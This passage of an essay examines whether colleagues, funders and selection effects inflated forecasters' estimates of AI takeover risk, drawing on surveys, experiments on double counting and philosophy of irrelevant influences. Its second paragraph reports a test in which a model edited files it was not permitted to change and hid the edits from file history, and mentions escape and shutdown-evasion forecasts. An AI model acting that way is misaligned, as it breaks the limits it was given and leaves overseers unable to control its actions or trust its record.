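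The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws on its own. The tracker's author counts this as about a year early, by matching Mythos to a model that *AI 2027* places in early 2027. But the scenario also describes a model from late 2025 as a good hacker, because it had learned to write code. By that measure, Mythos was a few months late. FutureSearch noted that Mythos hadn't reached the stage the scenario describes for January 2027, when a model could escape, copy itself and survive without human help.

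In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos, researchers told the model to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it did, then emailed one of them. This shows only that the model was able to escape, since it was following instructions. Another test bears more directly on takeover. The model found a way to edit files it wasn't supposed to change, then hid the edits from the file history without being asked. That is a small example of the behaviour that worries Lifland. But no sceptic seems to have published a probability for such behaviour in advance, so it isn't clear that this result should surprise someone who puts the risk of takeover at 1%.

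Direct forecasts of disaster are even less informative in the short run. In a post for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would permanently escape human control during 2026. If that doesn't happen, her Brier score on the question will be 0.00005, almost the same as the score of 0 for someone who thought it impossible.

The best test still to come may be whether METR finds by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves and evade shutdown, a question the sceptical and concerned forecasters chose in 2023. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. A positive finding would therefore favour the concerned side by 25 to 1, while a negative one would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.75). Even this question covers only what AI can do, not whether it would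 use those abilities to take control.

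## Could colleagues, employers and funders have raised the estimates?

No resolved question yet shows whose estimate of the danger is better, so the argument that forecasters absorbed their estimates from the people around them depends on signs of social influence in how they reached those numbers. Forecasters might defer to colleagues, count the same evidence more than once, gain money or standing from a high risk estimate, or work in a field that doubters keep leaving, and each of these would leave different evidence.

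### Deferring to colleagues

Forecasters defer when they change an estimate because of what someone else believes, without examining that person's reasons. If deference raised the movers' estimates, those estimates should have moved towards their new colleagues' figures, and the movers should struggle to name the argument that persuaded them. The closest evidence on record is Lifland's recollection that spending time around people with shorter timelines helped bring forward the date by which he expected AGI, but he was not describing a change in his risk estimate.

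Lifland had thought about whom to trust. Alongside Samotsvety's forecasts in September 2022, he ranked the sources he would defer to on existential risk from AI:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time forecasting AI risk, such as Cotra and Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. The combined forecasts of superforecasters
4. AI experts with great judgment who haven't spent much time forecasting the risk

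He gave little weight to anything else. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. He also thought most AI experts had incoherent views on the subject, because they don't see forecasting very powerful AI as their job. He ranked his own team above the superforecasters but admitted he was biased in doing so, and he was least sure where to rank the AI experts.

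How long someone spends studying AI risk depends partly on how large they think it is. Deferring to the people who have studied a question longest makes sense in most subjects, but here it can reinforce high estimates. Suppose 100 able people look into the risk, and half of them settle on 20% and half on 2%. Forty of the people at 20% and five of those at 2% then make a career of it. The average estimate of all 100 is 11%, but the average of the 45 who stay is 18%. A newcomer who defers to those 45 adopts 18%, decides the subject is important enough to work on, and in a few years becomes someone the next newcomer defers to. More people then hold the 18% estimate, even though nobody has found new evidence for it.

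In Lifland's own case, the rule would probably have pulled the other way, since Carlsmith and Samotsvety both gave lower estimates than he did.

Sam Clarke argued in October 2022, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that few people who quote an AGI date have worked it out themselves. Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's dates as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people, and thought that more openness about deference would also help discussions of the probability of doom. In a survey that followed, 91 forum users named the people they deferred to on timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were in the next group.

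The number who named themselves may be too high, because having your own view is prestigious on those forums and because people can defer without noticing. A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons may think the reasons convinced them when they only trusted the speaker. Lifland gave a reason for each of his six steps, but he could still have deferred to others without noticing.

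People outside the field also defer to those in it. In a reply to Sempere's essay, someone at the careers charity 80,000 Hours described "deferring at a discount" to worried experts and ending up with an estimate near 5%. They noted that this could reward insiders for exaggerating, since insiders could raise everyone else's estimates by raising their own.

### Counting one report three times

An example with invented numbers shows how far double counting can move an estimate. A forecaster starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and reads a report. They judge its evidence to be three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, so they triple the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%.

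Two colleagues then mention that they also find the risk high. If each had studied separate evidence of the same strength, the forecaster should multiply the odds by 3 twice more, which gives 27 to 19, or about 59%. But if both had only read the same report, the estimate should stay at 14%, because their opinions would add no new evidence. Wrongly counting just one of those opinions would raise it to 32%.

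Real colleagues usually add some evidence, because they have checked the report's reasoning and could have found a flaw in it. If each check is worth a factor of 1.2, the forecaster should end at about 19%, still far below 59%.

People double-count shared information even when they know exactly where it comes from. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid volunteers, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Half the volunteers saw those four numbers. The others saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three estimates: 10.5, 11 and 6. They could have worked out the original numbers from these, and they had all passed a quiz on how the system worked. Averaging the overlapping figures gives 9.88, because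 the 12 counts too heavily. The median answer was 8 among volunteers who saw the independent numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the overlapping ones.

Enke and Zimmermann also scored each person from 0, for handling the overlap correctly, to 1, for ignoring it completely. The median was 0.68 with overlapping numbers and 0.05 without. When they tripled the pay, people spent longer on the task but hardly did better, with a median of 0.65. The error almost disappeared in a simpler version with two computers. It also became much rarer when people saw both kinds of information, which drew their attention to the overlap.

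Top forecasters are probably better at this than the average student, but their task is harder because they have no diagram showing which colleague got which argument from whom.

The most likely case of double counting in the record is from 2022, when Lifland raised his estimate after hearing his teammates' views on Carlsmith's report, which he had also read. He learned from their reaction that strong forecasters hadn't found a fatal flaw in the report, which was useful, but it wasn't a second source of evidence about AI. He didn't say how much he raised his estimate, so the error, if he made one, could be very small.

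Double counting can lower risk estimates as well as raise them. In the experiment, answers were too high when the repeated number was high and too low when it was low. Superforecasters who have all learned to start from the same base rates, and who are reassured by each other's low estimates, could also double count and set their estimates too low.

### Pay and status

A forecaster whose salary depends on a risk being large has a reason not to conclude that it is small. If pay were driving the estimates, they should rise when forecasters take jobs in AI safety and fall when forecasters leave those jobs. People at AI companies should also give lower estimates than equally well-informed people at safety charities.

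*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a field with few large funders and very close personal ties. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. In London and the San Francisco Bay Area, researchers and funders often share offices and friends, and sometimes homes. The article warns that people in such a small circle may mistake groupthink for truth.

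No public record shows whether any mover's pay depended on their estimate. Judging by its spending, Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have wanted only alarming numbers. It employed Carlsmith when he first estimated 5%, and it funded both of the 2023 projects that left superforecasters largely unconvinced. Funders can still have subtler effects, such as drawing researchers to particular topics. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, considers mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) misguided, and he blames Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers for its popularity.

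At least one person took a job in this world and left as a critic. The philosopher David Thorstad spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had links to effective altruism. His contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. In *David Thorstad*, he told Pierson and Gibert, who had started their podcast with a grant from the effective altruism movement, that he had been in a building full of effective altruists. He now argues that existential risk isn't very high and that the focus on existential risk from AI has been a mistake.

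Status can influence people before they have a job in the field. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer writes that skills in mathematics and computer science already offered wealth, fun, respect and power, and that the only thing left to want was "cosmic significance", which work on existential risk promises. Lifland's estimate was already high before he went full-time, but that doesn't rule out a motive like this, which could have affected him in 2022. Nothing he has written suggests that it did.

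Money can also push estimates down. Erdil and Besiroglu, who argue against likely doom, have both worked for companies that build AI. Their financial interests match their views, just as a worried forecaster's do at a safety nonprofit. In both cases the view may have come first, since someone who expects AI to go well will be happier to build it. But employees of AI companies do face pressure over what they publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

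### When sceptics leave

If doubters leave a field, its average estimate rises even if nobody changes their mind. The average would also rise if employers hired only people whose estimates had already risen. Measuring the effect of departures would require estimates from the people who left, and nobody seems to have collected them.

Surveys of the people who remain are hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that AI experts who were less familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be less worried. This could be because good arguments make the people who study them more concerned, or because people who find the first argument weak are unlikely to read more. Only a study that followed the same people for several years could distinguish between these explanations.

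The departure of sceptics can't by itself raise anyone's estimate. It could have raised Lifland's only if he treated the remaining colleagues as a fair sample of everyone who had considered the question.

The people who stay also influence what newcomers hear. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the field's ideas spread through careers advice, web forums, research papers, prize competitions and AI forecasting. Forecasters who moved into the field therefore spread views as well as picking them up, and Lifland's 35% is now among the estimates that new forecasters will come across.

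### Have the estimates converged?

If colleagues make each other's estimates more alike, the movers' estimates should be close to what is typical in their field. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

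| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees (median) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Samotsvety (combined) | September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| Lifland | September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 35% |
| Sempere | January 2023 | "Doom" from AI, apparently by 2070 | About 10% |
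| Wildeford | 2023 | AI takeover by 2100 | 10% |

The summit question covered every cause, and some attendees didn't count a future in which AI is in charge but human values survive. Wildeford's closest equivalent is 12%, which includes his 2% for everyone dying of something other than AI. It rises to 16% if an AI-backed dictatorship also counts as disempowerment. On that basis, Lifland's estimate was well inside the range of the middle half of the field's leaders, Wildeford's was at the lower edge of that range, and Sempere's was probably below it.

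The forecasters gave their figures about three years before the survey, and nobody knows what they would say now, so the comparison isn't evidence of convergence. Samotsvety's 25% matches the summit median, but most of its members worked outside AI.

Answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, so the group can't be putting much pressure on anyone to choose a particular number. But nobody answered below 5%, so colleagues' influence may do more to make 1% seem unreasonable than to move people from 20% to 40%. Selection could also explain the lack of lower answers, since someone whose estimate was 1% would be less likely to attend a summit on existential risk.

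One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by the most central figures to read, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The objection was partly about a different result. Attendees strongly favoured more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, a cause that popular memos had promoted, and leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. The slight lean away from takeover work doesn't fit well with the theory that the field's leaders exaggerate its traditional worry to protect their budgets, though the memos could still have influenced it.

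Timelines allow a better test, because AI Futures Project's log gives dates for both Lifland and Kokotajlo. In 2021 Lifland's AGI median was 2060 and Kokotajlo's was 2029, a gap of 31 years. The gap had shrunk by 20 years by January 2024, when work began on *AI 2027*, so most of the convergence came before they worked on the scenario together. Kokotajlo's date had earlier moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020.

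Forecasters may come to agree because they respond sensibly to the same evidence or because they copy each other. If evidence is the cause, it should also move outsiders who can see it. Superforecasters outside the field have moved in the same direction on AI's importance and probably on its timing, which suggests that much of the movement on those questions was learning. Their estimates of catastrophe don't support the same conclusion about that risk.

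### Does a social cause undermine a belief?

Philosophers have debated a similar puzzle. In 1961, G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had trained at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Cohen was disturbed to realise that he probably believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. A forecaster at an AI organisation might likewise suspect that they would put the risk at 1% if they had stayed in their old job.

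White (2010) points out in *You just believe that because* that the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. If I believe Tom's new baby is a boy because I remember that the baby is named Owen, my memory both causes the belief and supports it. A trustworthy colleague's opinion can do the same. White argues that when a cause isn't a reason, any remaining worry comes from something else, such as disagreement among intelligent people. On this view, Lifland should care that many excellent forecasters give far lower estimates, but learning that his colleagues had influenced him would add no separate reason for doubt.

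Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees, and offers a case that doesn't depend on disagreement. In an experiment, you read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that primed them towards one reading of the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't argue that you must have been lucky because pet therapy does work, since your judgment of the data is what is in doubt. The experimenters could in theory have been primed too, but they have no particular reason to think so and can carry on as before.

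Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. People who learn that something irrelevant influenced a belief therefore should revise it only if they also have grounds for thinking that the influence made them less reliable.

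For a mover, this means asking whether anything besides the arguments about AI gives reason to think that the field distorts people's judgment more than it informs them. A forecaster who considers AI organisations and general forecasting teams equally good at finding the truth is in Cohen's position, and should be less confident. So should a superforecaster whose estimate is 0.38% but would have been different after a few years at the AI Futures Project. Someone whose estimate is 35%, and who sees an even chance that social pressure alone raised it from 10%, might settle on the midpoint, 22.5%. But Vavova gives no general formula for the size of the correction, and warns that people sometimes can't correct at all because they don't know how they were influenced.

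Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning that a belief has a social cause is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. It can be a reason to investigate further. Lifland's case looks like one of these.

### Critics and defenders of the field

Thorstad says people hold longtermist views partly because the future could be enormous, which he considers a decent argument, and partly because the community grew out of transhumanism, a movement long interested in space and radical technology. He says this history helps explain why these ideas took hold in this community, but he doesn't treat it as a refutation. He disputes high estimates mainly because he thinks they lack evidence.

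Other critics focus on how the field presents itself to outsiders. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has written that some claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to dismiss the people there as overconfident beginners.

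Some defenders say the field's closeness has practical benefits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. These are sensible reasons to work with familiar people, but doing so also makes it more likely that everyone hears the same arguments from the same sources.

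In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) looks for the root causes of doubt about AI risk, rather than of belief in it. He draws parallels between this doubt and other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Since believers and sceptics can each point to causes of the other's view, finding such a cause isn't enough to refute a view.

A reader who replied to Sempere's essay agreed that there was some social pressure to worry about AI, but thought the pressure outside the community not to worry was stronger. The idea that AI might kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and this reader found it easier to weigh the arguments properly when they had peers to discuss them with. If that is common, joining the field could raise a forecaster's estimate by removing an existing bias. It could also raise the estimate by introducing a new bias, and the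 forecaster might not be able to tell which had happened.
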